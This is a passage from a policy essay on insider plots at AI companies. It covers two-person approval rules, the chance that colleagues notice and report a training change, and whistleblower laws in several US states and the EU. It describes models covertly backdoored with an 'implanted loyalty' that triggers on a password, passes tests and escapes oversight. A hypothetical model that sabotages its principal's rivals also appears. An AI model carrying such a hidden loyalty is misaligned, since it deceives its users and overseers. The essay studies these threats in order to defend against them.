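Bunn considers the proportional version more plausible, because many facilities employ large numbers of guards and their managers evidently don't believe that six guards are worth nothing. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation can only show what would happen if the mechanisms had a given strength. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded discussion at Stanford, Sagan later recalled that the exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work there was on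 insiders.

Two approvers may each become less careful because they rely on the other. Suppose one approver catches 20% of malicious changes. Two equally careful approvers who work independently would catch 36%. If each becomes less careful because of the other, together they will still catch more than one approver working alone, unless each one's rate falls by almost half, to below about 10.6%. A drop that large could easily happen if approvers can see that the other has already clicked "approve", so the system should hide the first decision until the second person has made theirs.

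### Emergency powers

An attentive approver is of little use if somebody can overrule them. In June 1984 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, ordered an operation against Sikh separatists who had taken over the Golden Temple in Amritsar. After death threats, officials suggested moving the Sikh bodyguards at her residence to the outer perimeter. As Bunn and Sagan recount, Gandhi refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if she removed one community from her house. On 31 October two of the guards, a long-serving favourite and one who had recently joined, assassinated her.

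Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security professionals for purely personal or political reasons. That seems a little harsh on Gandhi, who had a respectable reason. Most of the guards she would have moved were presumably loyal, and moving them because of their religion would have been unjust. But people who want to suspend a safeguard can usually give a respectable reason, so a company can't rely on how good the reason is when deciding whether to allow it.

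An AI company needs some emergency powers, because if a model starts revealing customers' private data in the middle of the night, somebody has to act before a second person wakes up. The company could let one person on duty take the model offline or restore the last approved version, but still require a second person for anything new. Under that rule, the employee who altered Grok's instructions at 3:15 in the morning could have restored the previous version to remove an instruction that was causing trouble, but could not have added a new one.

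Under this arrangement, customers may lose a service for several hours while the company looks for an approver, and the previous version may have faults of its own. A large company can reduce the delay by keeping approvers on duty in different time zones.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest protection against collusion is to have the system choose the approver at random after the author has submitted the change. Suppose 50 people can make training changes, and the author has one accomplice among the other 49. The accomplice has about a 2% chance of reviewing any one change. If the plot needs five changes, the chance that the accomplice reviews all of them is less than one in 280 million. Random choice also makes coercion harder, since an outsider wouldn't know in advance which reviewer to threaten.

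But not all 49 people will understand the change. If only four colleagues know enough about the data to review it, the chance of drawing the accomplice rises to 25%. With a single approver, the company has to choose between someone likely to be independent and someone likely to notice something wrong. It could instead use two approvers, drawing one at random from the author's field and the other from anywhere else in the company.

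**Approvers from another team** are less likely to fear the author's boss or share the author's bonus, but they take longer because they have to learn what the data is for. Paying them a fixed salary with no launch bonus removes a motive to approve, but it may also leave them indifferent to other people's deadlines. Norman warns that when security measures get in the way of work, the most dedicated employees defeat them. Engineers who have to wait three days for an approval will probably look for a way round it.

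**Approvers from outside the company** are the only ones whose careers don't depend on its chief executive. They may still depend on the company, though, if it pays their fees and can choose another firm next year. They would also need access to data and methods that the company considers valuable secrets, and each of them becomes another insider who might steal or leak those secrets. Sending them every routine change would be too slow, but they could approve releases and a random sample of the other changes.

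**Requiring three people instead of two**, an author and two approvers, means plotters must recruit one more person to control the whole decision. Russia's nuclear weapons guards work under a three-man rule, according to Bunn. If the author had two accomplices among the 49 colleagues and the system chose both approvers at random, the chance of getting both accomplices would be about one in 1,200. With only one accomplice, at least one approver would always be outside the plot, though that person might still miss the change.

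The main drawback of a second approver is the time it takes. If the 50 employees propose 100 changes a week and a proper review takes an hour, second reviews add 100 hours of work a week, enough to occupy two and a half people full time. An organisation that doesn't pay for this extra work may get worse checks. In Bunn's account of the guards, some American nuclear plants after 2001 reportedly kept their existing guards on longer hours, which left them tired, or hired new ones quickly with less thorough background checks. An AI company that adds approvals without adding staff could likewise find that both reviewers are less careful than a single reviewer would have been.

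**Planted test changes** measure how many bad changes approvers catch and give approvers a reason to keep looking. Bunn notes that people who guard against something that almost never happens become complacent. If tests come every few weeks, approvers expect to see bad changes regularly. Nuclear plants test their guards with mock attacks, but the guards know when a test is taking place, which makes it less realistic. A company can avoid this by mixing its tests into ordinary work without warning.

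Bunn recommends that people outside the guard force design such exercises, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. For the same reason, people other than the approvers should design the tests for approvers. The tests take time, and they could damage trust if managers use the results to punish people. They also measure attention better than honesty, because an approver who catches every planted change could still let a bad change through for a friend.

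Some remedies try to change how the accomplice behaves. In an article for *Scientific American*, Leib suggests reminding groups of the people their dishonesty would harm, acting on even small deceptions, and forgiving participants who come forward. A company would struggle to do the last two together. If it punishes every small lapse, an engineer who has approved one suspicious change as a favour may keep quiet, and that engineer is the person who could explain what the favour was for. The company could treat self-reported lapses much more leniently than those it discovers.

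Finally, the company can give its executives no override. The chief executive could still decide what the company builds and when to launch it, but would need an approver for a training change like anybody else. The inconvenience should be small, since a chief executive rarely has a legitimate reason to edit training data personally.

A two-person rule protects only against people who cannot change it, and a chief executive who cannot override the rule may still be able to order somebody to change it. The company could require outside directors to approve any change, but a founder with a majority of the votes may be able to replace the directors. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose. They think government oversight is harder to remove because no company leader can abolish it alone, and that safeguards are more likely to survive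 if they work efficiently and people understand why they exist.

Even a leader who can abolish the rule would find it hard to do so secretly. The 50 people who need an approval for every training change would notice if the system stopped requiring one.

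## Would a colleague notice, and would they report it?

Plotters who get a change past the approval system still work among colleagues who might expose them. For that to happen, the plot has to leave a trace, and a colleague outside the plot has to see it, realize it may be a sign of wrongdoing, and tell someone who can act. If each of these four steps had a 50% chance, a given colleague would report about one plot in 16.

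Few people are well placed to see any trace of a plot. Karl Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit that supports employees worried about serious problems at AI companies. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 interview, he estimated that perhaps a few thousand people worldwide could spot the most serious of these problems. Only a small fraction of those people would work near a particular plot.

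### Traces with innocent explanations

A colleague who notices signs of an implanted loyalty will probably see something slightly odd that also happens in an ordinary week, rather than anything that looks criminal by itself.

| Trace | Ordinary explanation | What a colleague could check |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples that nobody on the team remembers adding | An outside supplier sent them, or an AI agent wrote them | Who submitted them, and whether the stated source has a record of them |
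| A training run that nobody seems to have requested | A researcher tried out an idea overnight | Whose instruction started it, and where the resulting weights went |
| A meeting closed to people who usually attend | The company is protecting an unreleased product | Whether anyone outside the group knows what it is for |
| A gap in the logs | The monitoring system broke down | Whether anybody changed the training data during the gap |
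| A model that is unusually kind about one person | So is the text it learned from | Whether earlier versions of the model did the same |

AI companies are secretive for reasons that have nothing to do with plots. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Koch, recalled a former OpenAI employee who often could not tell the person next to him what he was working on. In an office like that, a closed meeting gives colleagues no reason for suspicion. Gaps in monitoring can be innocent too. Koch knew of a leading AI company whose monitoring stopped working for three or four weeks after a major release.

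When thousands of AI agents are at work, a training run that no person remembers requesting doesn't stand out much, and the engineer who finds it may assume that an agent launched it as part of a larger task.

Several of these traces together would be much more suspicious than any one of them. An engineer who knew that somebody had added unexplained conversations, started an unrequested run and then kept people out of the review meeting would probably ask questions. But when duties are separated, the data team sees only the conversations, the infrastructure team sees only the run, and the people kept out of the meeting see neither. A company could compensate by giving a small group, preferably one that does not answer to the chief executive, access to every team's records.

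### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, says an intern tampered with the code of an internal model-training project in June and July 2024, and that he was unhappy with how it had allocated resources. The company dismissed the intern, a doctoral student named Tian Keyu, that August (TechNode, 2024). It later sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) notes that a claim of this size against an intern is unusual. ByteDance said the tampering disrupted one research project but no official ones. Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* reports that the company also rejected rumours that the damage ran to millions of dollars and thousands of graphics processors.

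Public accounts do not explain how ByteDance traced the changes to Tian, so the case does not show which control worked. The timing is more informative because, by the company's account, the interference lasted into a second month even though people whose training jobs are going wrong have every reason to look for the cause.

Sabotage that breaks something gets investigated because somebody wants their experiment working again. With an implanted loyalty, the model trains normally, scores well on its tests and launches on time, so the team has no similar reason to look. The people it harms are customers, or citizens of a country whose government uses the model, and they can't see the training run, so a colleague has to find it.

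Tian's record would not have made his colleagues wary either. In December 2024, a paper with him as first of five authors won an award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Yicai Global reports that the paper came from ByteDance's commercial technology department and Peking University.

### How many people report what they see

*To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) gave 149 people a chance to report misconduct. An experimenter asked each of them to write a statement encouraging other students to join a distressing study of sensory deprivation, without mentioning its risks. Of the 149, 77% wrote the statement, 14% refused and 9% reported the experimenter to an ethics committee. When the researchers described the situation to other people, about 65% predicted that they would report it.

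Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 15%. It could also be quite different at an AI company. The participants had only a few minutes and nobody to consult, and a misleading advertisement for a student experiment is a much smaller wrong than a secretly loyal model. On the other hand, none of them risked a job or a friendship by reporting a stranger. The gap between 65% and 9% is more useful than either number because it gives us reason to distrust any survey that asks AI engineers whether they would speak up.

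The experiment also found no significant difference in personality among people who complied, refused or reported. If the same is true at work, a company cannot use personality tests to hire people who will report a plot, just as it cannot use them to screen out people who will join one.

The stakes are higher in real companies, but researchers can study only the wrongdoing that somebody discovered. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) looked at who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 19%, industry regulators 16%, auditors 14%, the media 14%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, 6%.

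Employees exposed more frauds than any group of professionals did, but other people still exposed four out of five. Outsiders can compare a company's accounts with its suppliers' invoices or its tax returns. They have no similar records to check an AI company's training data against, so exposing an implanted loyalty depends far more on employees.

In later work, the same three economists estimated how many corporate frauds go undetected. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny than other companies. The economists used the number of older frauds this scrutiny revealed to calculate that only about a third of frauds are detected in normal times. The true share may be lower, because the calculation assumes that the scrutiny found every fraud. If employees exposed 19% of detected frauds, they exposed only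 about 6% of all frauds.

#### Why the 43% figure is less reassuring than it looks

People who argue for whistleblowing often cite the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of fraud inside organisations that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them, almost three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they exposed about 24% of the known frauds, which is fairly close to the 19% in the study of large companies.

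But an investigator can only send ACFE a case that somebody has already found. Suppose organisations discovered 100 frauds, 43 of them through tips. ACFE would report 43% whether there had been 1,000 frauds in total or 10,000, but tips would have exposed 4.3% of all frauds in the first case and 0.43% in the second. The 43% figure is good evidence that an organisation should have a way to receive tips, but it doesn't measure how likely a particular plot is to produce one.

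ACFE also found that 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, but investigators recorded these signs after they knew who was guilty, and many honest colleagues would show one too. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The figure was 11 months at organisations with a hotline or another formal reporting channel and 17 months at those without. Hotlines may have exposed some of these frauds sooner, but organisations that set one up probably also take more care in other ways.

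Even 11 months is slow for this purpose, since an AI company can train and release a new model in much less time.

### What the chain implies for a small number of witnesses

Let t be the chance that the plot leaves a trace people could see, N the number of colleagues who work near it, w the chance that any one of them sees the trace, u the chance that someone who sees it understands it, and r the chance that someone who understands it reports it. The chance P of at least one report is:

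P = t[1 − (1 − wur)^N]

The part in square brackets works like the formula for approvers, with wur as each colleague's chance of making a report, and t allows for plots that leave no trace. In the table, t is 0.9 and w is 0.5. The lower r comes from the experiment on students. The two numbers of colleagues are the rough estimates for a change to one team's data and a change that goes all the way to release.

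| Chance of understanding (u) | Chance of reporting (r) | 5 colleagues | 50 colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 4% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 8% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 17% | 78% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 31% | 89% |

Nobody has measured u or r for an implanted loyalty, so the figures are useful only for showing the pattern. With five colleagues, a plot has a better than two-thirds chance of going unreported, even under generous assumptions. Doubling the chance that people understand what they see helps about as much as doubling the chance that they speak up, and it may be easier, because a company can teach engineers in an afternoon what a suspicious training change looks like.

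The right-hand column is probably too optimistic because colleagues, like approvers, can all miss the same thing or leave the checking to each other. But a witness who is only puzzled can mention what they saw to a colleague who knows enough to recognise it.

### Why some witnesses speak and others keep quiet

Whether a colleague reports a concern depends heavily on how certain they are. Research by Miceli, Near and colleagues, described in The Psychologist, suggests that people weigh what they could lose by speaking up against the chance of stopping the wrongdoing, and that those with strong evidence and some leverage rate that chance higher. The researchers advise organisations to teach staff what counts as sufficient evidence. They also warn that witnesses may give up when co-workers dismiss the concern. In an implanted-loyalty case, the witness might well first ask the engineer who made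 the change, who will have an explanation ready.

AI staff are less likely than most to have this certainty. In AIWI's survey of people working at leading AI companies, about half had little confidence that they could judge whether something was a serious risk. One respondent worried about turning a minor issue into a major crisis. No respondent was confident that the government would understand a report and act on it.

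**The seniority of the wrongdoer** affects both what a witness believes and whom they can tell. ACFE found that whistleblowers who didn't use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor (32% of these reports). That is sensible for ordinary theft, but not when the supervisor is running the plot. A witness may also doubt that the chief executive, who decides what the company authorises, has done anything unauthorised. Junior employees would need to know that nobody, at any rank, may secretly make a model loyal to a person, and the easiest way to tell them is in a written policy.

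Fear of losing money discourages reporting at AI companies more than at most employers, because so much of the pay comes as shares. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* reports that these shares, which he had already earned, made up 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story, and has since dropped the policy. But most of its staff could still lose lucrative future payouts if it dismissed them, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

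Suppose an engineer is due to receive $2 million in shares over the next few years and thinks that reporting a plot carries a 20% risk of being fired and losing them. The expected loss is $400,000. A law against retaliation could reduce that risk, but it would not protect the engineer from a fall in the share price. If news of the plot cut the price by 10%, the engineer would lose $200,000 even if the company did not retaliate. Colleagues with similar holdings would lose a similar amount, and they might blame the engineer if they knew who had reported the plot.

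Rewards can offset some of this. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009, revised version) found that access to information and the prospect of money both made people significantly more likely to expose a fraud. Employees who exposed fraud generally seemed to end up worse off, except, according to Business Ethics (2010), those who could sue over false claims made to the government and keep part of the money recovered. The economists found that these rewards did not increase frivolous suits.

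It is unclear whether such a lawsuit could cover a developer that sold the government a secretly loyal model. The SEC also pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, but an implanted loyalty need not involve an offence that the SEC could penalise. An AI company could offer its own reward, as software companies do for people who find security flaws. Somebody might plant a trace in order to find it and claim the reward. The company could guard against this by paying only after it had used the logs to identify who made the change, which it would have to do anyway.

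**Loyalty to the mission** can make a colleague more or less likely to report. In psychological experiments, people who give more weight to fairness are more willing to report wrongdoing, and those who give more weight to loyalty are less willing. Many people join an AI company because they think it will handle a dangerous technology better than its rivals would. Such a person might go to great lengths to stop a corrupt executive, or might keep quiet because a scandal would give the lead to a company they trust less. Plotters could also appeal to the mission by telling a worried colleague that the hidden behaviour is a secret safety measure.

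### What staff at AI companies report about themselves

The surveys so far are discouraging, though none is very strong. AIWI sent its questionnaire through its own contacts and a public appeal, so worried employees were probably more likely to answer. At companies that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy, 55% of respondents did not know it existed or where to find it. More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. Some were afraid even to ask. One former employee said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal reporting, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*.

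*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a newer survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Fear of an industry blacklist was a reason for 42%, and fear of losing shares for 40%. The survey comes from a marketing agency, and its question covered doubts about a model's accuracy or capability as well as its safety, so the 82% would include someone who let an exaggerated claim pass in a meeting two years ago. That person might behave quite differently after finding that a colleague had secretly altered a model.

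Using a different method, researchers at the University of Manchester similarly found that AI engineers recognise ethical risks in their work but that workplace culture keeps them from acting. They plan to test this with a larger survey. AIWI is also working with Coventry University to survey staff at six leading companies and ask what stops them from speaking up.

AI employees' actions over the past year are more encouraging than their answers. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed a letter about the dangers of the technology (Fortune, 2026). In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. A colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying" (The Irish Times, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Two months later, more than two dozen sources spoke to a reporter about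 the risks of unreleased Anthropic and OpenAI models (Mills, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026).

These people had two advantages that a witness to a plot would lack. Their colleagues were already discussing the concern, so they didn't have to work out alone whether it was real. The anonymous ones could also hide among hundreds of others who knew the same facts. AIWI found 16 cases in the year to February 2026 of insiders raising concerns anonymously through journalists. Several involved decisions that many employees must have known about, such as OpenAI's reported cut in safety testing time from months to days.

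If only four people could have seen an unexplained change to a dataset, anyone who reports it is easy to identify. OpenAI has reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that compares news stories based on leaks with internal messages and documents to find out who had access to the information. Letting far more people read the training records than can edit them would also help protect a witness, who would be one of several hundred possible sources.

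A company could also make it easier to raise a concern. An engineer can ask where 400 conversations came from without accusing anybody or being certain of anything. If the company has a place to send such questions, and somebody outside the team answers them, it can learn of oddities from people who would never think of themselves as whistleblowers. It could test whether people ask, much as it tests approvers, by leaving a harmless oddity in plain view, such as a small training run with no owner, and counting how many of the people who opened the record asked about it.

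## What happens to a report once it is made?

Suppose an engineer at a large AI developer in California compares two versions of a model and notices that the newer one tends to avoid criticising the company's chief executive. Its fine-tuning data includes 300 conversations about the company's leaders that nobody on the team remembers ordering. The person who approved them has worked for the chief executive for years. The engineer has no proof, but could take the suspicion to a manager, the company's anonymous channel, a director, a regulator or a journalist.

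### Reporting inside the company

A manager is the easiest person to reach, and may already know that the conversations came from a supplier. A manager who doesn't know will probably ask the person who approved them. If the engineer's suspicion is right, that question warns the plotters before anyone has secured the records. An engineer who is only puzzled can sensibly ask a manager where the data came from, but one who already suspects the chief executive should probably go elsewhere.

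The next option is the anonymous channel. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53 and in force since January 2026, requires one at the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report, and at least once a quarter it must share all reports with its officers and directors. If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person.

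This exception protects the engineer less than it seems to. The company doesn't have to show the chief executive the report, but nothing in the provision forbids it. The exception also applies only if the engineer has accused the chief executive. If the engineer cautiously asks about 300 strange conversations without accusing anyone, the report would go to the chief executive with the rest of that quarter's reports. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) forbids the company to share the report, or any update on it, with the accused officer. But this ban also applies only if the engineer has accused the officer, and in both states the chief executive's closest deputies may still receive the report.

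An employee needs only good faith to use California's channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" the report to claim protection from retaliation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Someone who honestly reports a weak suspicion, and whose name then leaks, may have no claim under that section.

Companies' own policies could fill such gaps, but when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compared seven developers in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI's policy, from October 2024, bans retaliation and gives staff an anonymous hotline. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, also from October 2024, Anthropic promised a way to report breaches of that policy anonymously to the officer in charge of it, and a route to the board if the report was about that officer.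 Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

Under either promise, the engineer still wouldn't know who would investigate the chief executive. Anthropic's route to the board was for complaints about one officer, and a secret loyalty might not breach the scaling policy. A useful policy would name an outside law firm or an independent director to receive any report about an executive, and would give the recipient the power to preserve records without asking management. SB 53 requires companies to tell the relevant staff about their legal rights, but it doesn't require companies to publish their reporting policies.

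### Theranos and the limits of a board

Directors are the only people inside the company who can, in principle, dismiss the chief executive. But they depend on the chief executive for most of what they know about the company, and may have joined the board because they admire the founder.

Theranos, a Californian start-up founded by Elizabeth Holmes, claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. Tyler Shultz, a young employee, found that its devices were unreliable and that it was mishandling its quality checks. In April 2014 he wrote to Holmes. Her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, sent a scathing reply, and Shultz resigned. Tyler had better access to a director than almost any employee has, because his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, sat on the board, but George believed Holmes.

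Reports to a journalist and a regulator worked better. Shultz and a former colleague, Erika Cheung, became sources for John Carreyrou of *The Wall Street Journal*, who published his first article on the company in October 2015. The month before, Cheung had written to the federal agency that regulates laboratories, and its inspectors visited within days. In January 2016 the agency announced that they had found problems that put patients in immediate danger. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022. Theranos's lawyers had pursued Shultz, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence.

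The agency's findings came 21 months after Shultz's email, even though the regulator had the power to enter the laboratory and its inspectors knew what a failed quality check looked like. An engineer with a suspicious dataset has no such regulator to write to. The Theranos devices also gave wrong results that anyone could check against another laboratory's, while a model with an implanted loyalty may pass every test its customers run.

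### Does California's law cover the engineer?

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include unauthorised changes to a model's weights that cause injury or property damage. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could read the definition broadly, to include anybody who works on information security, or narrowly, to include only part of the safety team. Our engineer, who prepares fine-tuning data, might or might not be covered. A contractor doing the same job is probably not covered, because the state's whistleblower law applies only to employees.

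A covered employee's report also has to qualify, which it does if it describes a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

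A dormant loyalty fits this definition badly. A model that secretly serves the chief executive is arguably evading its users' control, even if the chief executive could claim to speak for the developer. But the engineer would still need reason to foresee a disaster on the required scale. That may be possible if the company sells the model to run power stations. If the model flatters the chief executive, or quietly steers voters towards their preferred candidate, it may cause no deaths or property damage.

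The wording also does not treat all loyalties alike. The Institute notes that the clause on crimes does not cover a crime that a human directs the model to commit, however large. The clause might therefore cover a model that decides for itself to sabotage its principal's rivals, but not one that waits for the principal's password before acting. The wording also excludes all lawful activity of the federal government, which could complicate a report about a loyalty to a federal official.

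The engineer has a better chance with the Act's other category, a breach of the Act itself. Large developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and not make materially false statements about how they apply it. The framework must cover how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders. If the company wrote in its framework that two people independently approve every training change, and somebody added the 300 conversations without that approval, the company may have broken the law whether or not the model is loyal to anyone. The engineer would need reasonable cause to believe only that the approval was missing, and might be able to check that in the logs in an afternoon. A breach is harder to establish if the framework is vague. California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports such a breach to the authorities,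 not just covered employees.

Without a breach of that kind, it is less clear which law the plotters have broken. Banerjee and Aarne warn that the main US computer-crime statute may not cover people with authorised access, and a chief executive could argue that their own access was authorised by definition. The engineer doesn't have to settle this, because a reasonable belief that someone broke the law is enough. It may also help to look for clearer offences, such as telling a government customer that the model is impartial while knowing it isn't.

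If the company retaliates, SB 53 helps a covered employee in court. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, and the company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order a temporary remedy while the case continues and award legal fees to an employee who wins. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which the Institute considers far too small to deter a company of this size.

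### Other states, Europe and Congress

| Law | People protected | Would a dormant loyalty count? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety-related staff; other employees who report a breach | Only if it could cause a catastrophe or the company broke the Act | In force since January 2026 |
| Connecticut's Act | Safety-related staff | Less likely than in California | In force since October 2026 |
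| Illinois's Act and general whistleblower law | Employees | Yes, if the employee believes in good faith that it is unlawful or a serious public danger | New Act in force from January 2027 |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Yes, if the person reasonably believes the same | In force |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Employees, former workers, contractors, suppliers and job applicants | If it may breach the EU's AI Act | Explicitly covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
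| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees, former employees and contractors | Probably, if it breaks federal law or endangers the public | Still a bill in November 2026 |

Connecticut's Act mostly follows California's but omits the category that best fits a dormant loyalty, which covers models that evade control. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation. Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI legislation* notes that California lets whistleblowers sue under its Act, while the attorney general enforces the new rules in Connecticut.

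The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, repeats California's definitions almost word for word. It also amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a breach of the Act in good faith. That law already protected reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths, and it lists board members among the people an employee can report to. From 2028, the largest developers will also need a yearly audit by an independent firm with access to all the material it reasonably needs, according to the National Law Review. The Illinois Act doesn't require these developers to publish a safety framework until 2028 either, so for the first year their employees in Illinois will have no state-required framework to accuse the company of breaking.

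New York appears to have retreated from protecting AI whistleblowers. The first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. In March 2026 the state removed that section, along with a yearly audit, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

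The loss matters less because New York's general law is unusually broad. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* bars employers from punishing someone for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a serious public danger, even if it breaks no law. It also protects an engineer who refuses to take part, for example by declining to approve the 300 conversations. Employees must normally give the employer a chance to correct the problem before they go to a public body, but two exceptions suit a case against a chief executive. Employees can skip this step if they reasonably believe that telling a supervisor would lead somebody to destroy evidence, or that the supervisor already knows and won't act.

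The EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, as Koivula and Koch explain. According to AIWI, to be protected a person needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep the models secure, so an unapproved change to such a model could well be a breach. An engineer in San Francisco might report their company to the EU, but should not count on European law to prevent their dismissal.

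The federal bill would close several of these gaps by protecting contractors and former employees nationwide and covering a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both houses, and many of them have promised to investigate technology companies.

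Congress could also weaken the engineer's legal protection. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the federal rules had no whistleblower section, employees would have to rely on general state laws, and California's covers only reports of lawbreaking.

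### What a regulator can do with the report

On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct at AI companies (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office has a confidential online portal for such complaints. According to Mondaq, the laws she has said she can use include New York's data-security law, the federal computer-crime statute and, from January, the RAISE Act.

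In November she also created a unit to enforce AI laws and provide technical expertise to the rest of her office, as Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes. The unit may help the engineer more than another statute would, because an official who doesn't know what fine-tuning data is will struggle to decide whether 300 conversations justify a subpoena.

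California's attorney general can receive the report, but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the office has a clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. The state's emergency services office, which receives companies' own incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the whistleblower reports the attorney general's office has reviewed, which should give the first official indication of how many people use the law.

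People with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models can report to the EU's AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. According to eucrim, the office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days, decide within 14 whether the case falls within its powers, and give feedback on any action within three months, or six in exceptional cases. That is quick for a regulator, but a company can release a model and begin training its successor in three months, so the engineer should put anything urgent, such as a planned release date, at the top of the report.

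### Journalists, outside evaluators and the OpenAI dismissals

A journalist can't demand a company's logs, but can find other witnesses and publish without waiting for a legal mandate. The engineer takes a larger legal risk by going to the press. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says SB 53 stops companies from using confidentiality agreements to prevent employees from speaking publicly, but the Act's wording protects only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not to the press. The general laws in Illinois and New York don't list journalists either. The EU directive does protect public disclosure in some situations, such as when the danger is urgent or an official report would probably lead to retaliation.

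Outside evaluators are in a similar position to journalists. SB 53 does not list them as recipients of protected reports, even though they understand models and already work with the company. The law doesn't protect evaluators from retaliation either, as the Institute notes, so a company could end its contract with one that started asking about the chief executive.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated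 with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Neither side has mentioned an implanted loyalty, and an outsider can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets. But an engineer considering showing 300 conversations to an evaluator will notice that three specialists lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with an evaluator. It is safer to find out first, preferably from a lawyer, what the company allows staff to share with evaluators. US trade-secret law gives people immunity when they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report a suspected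 breach of the law.

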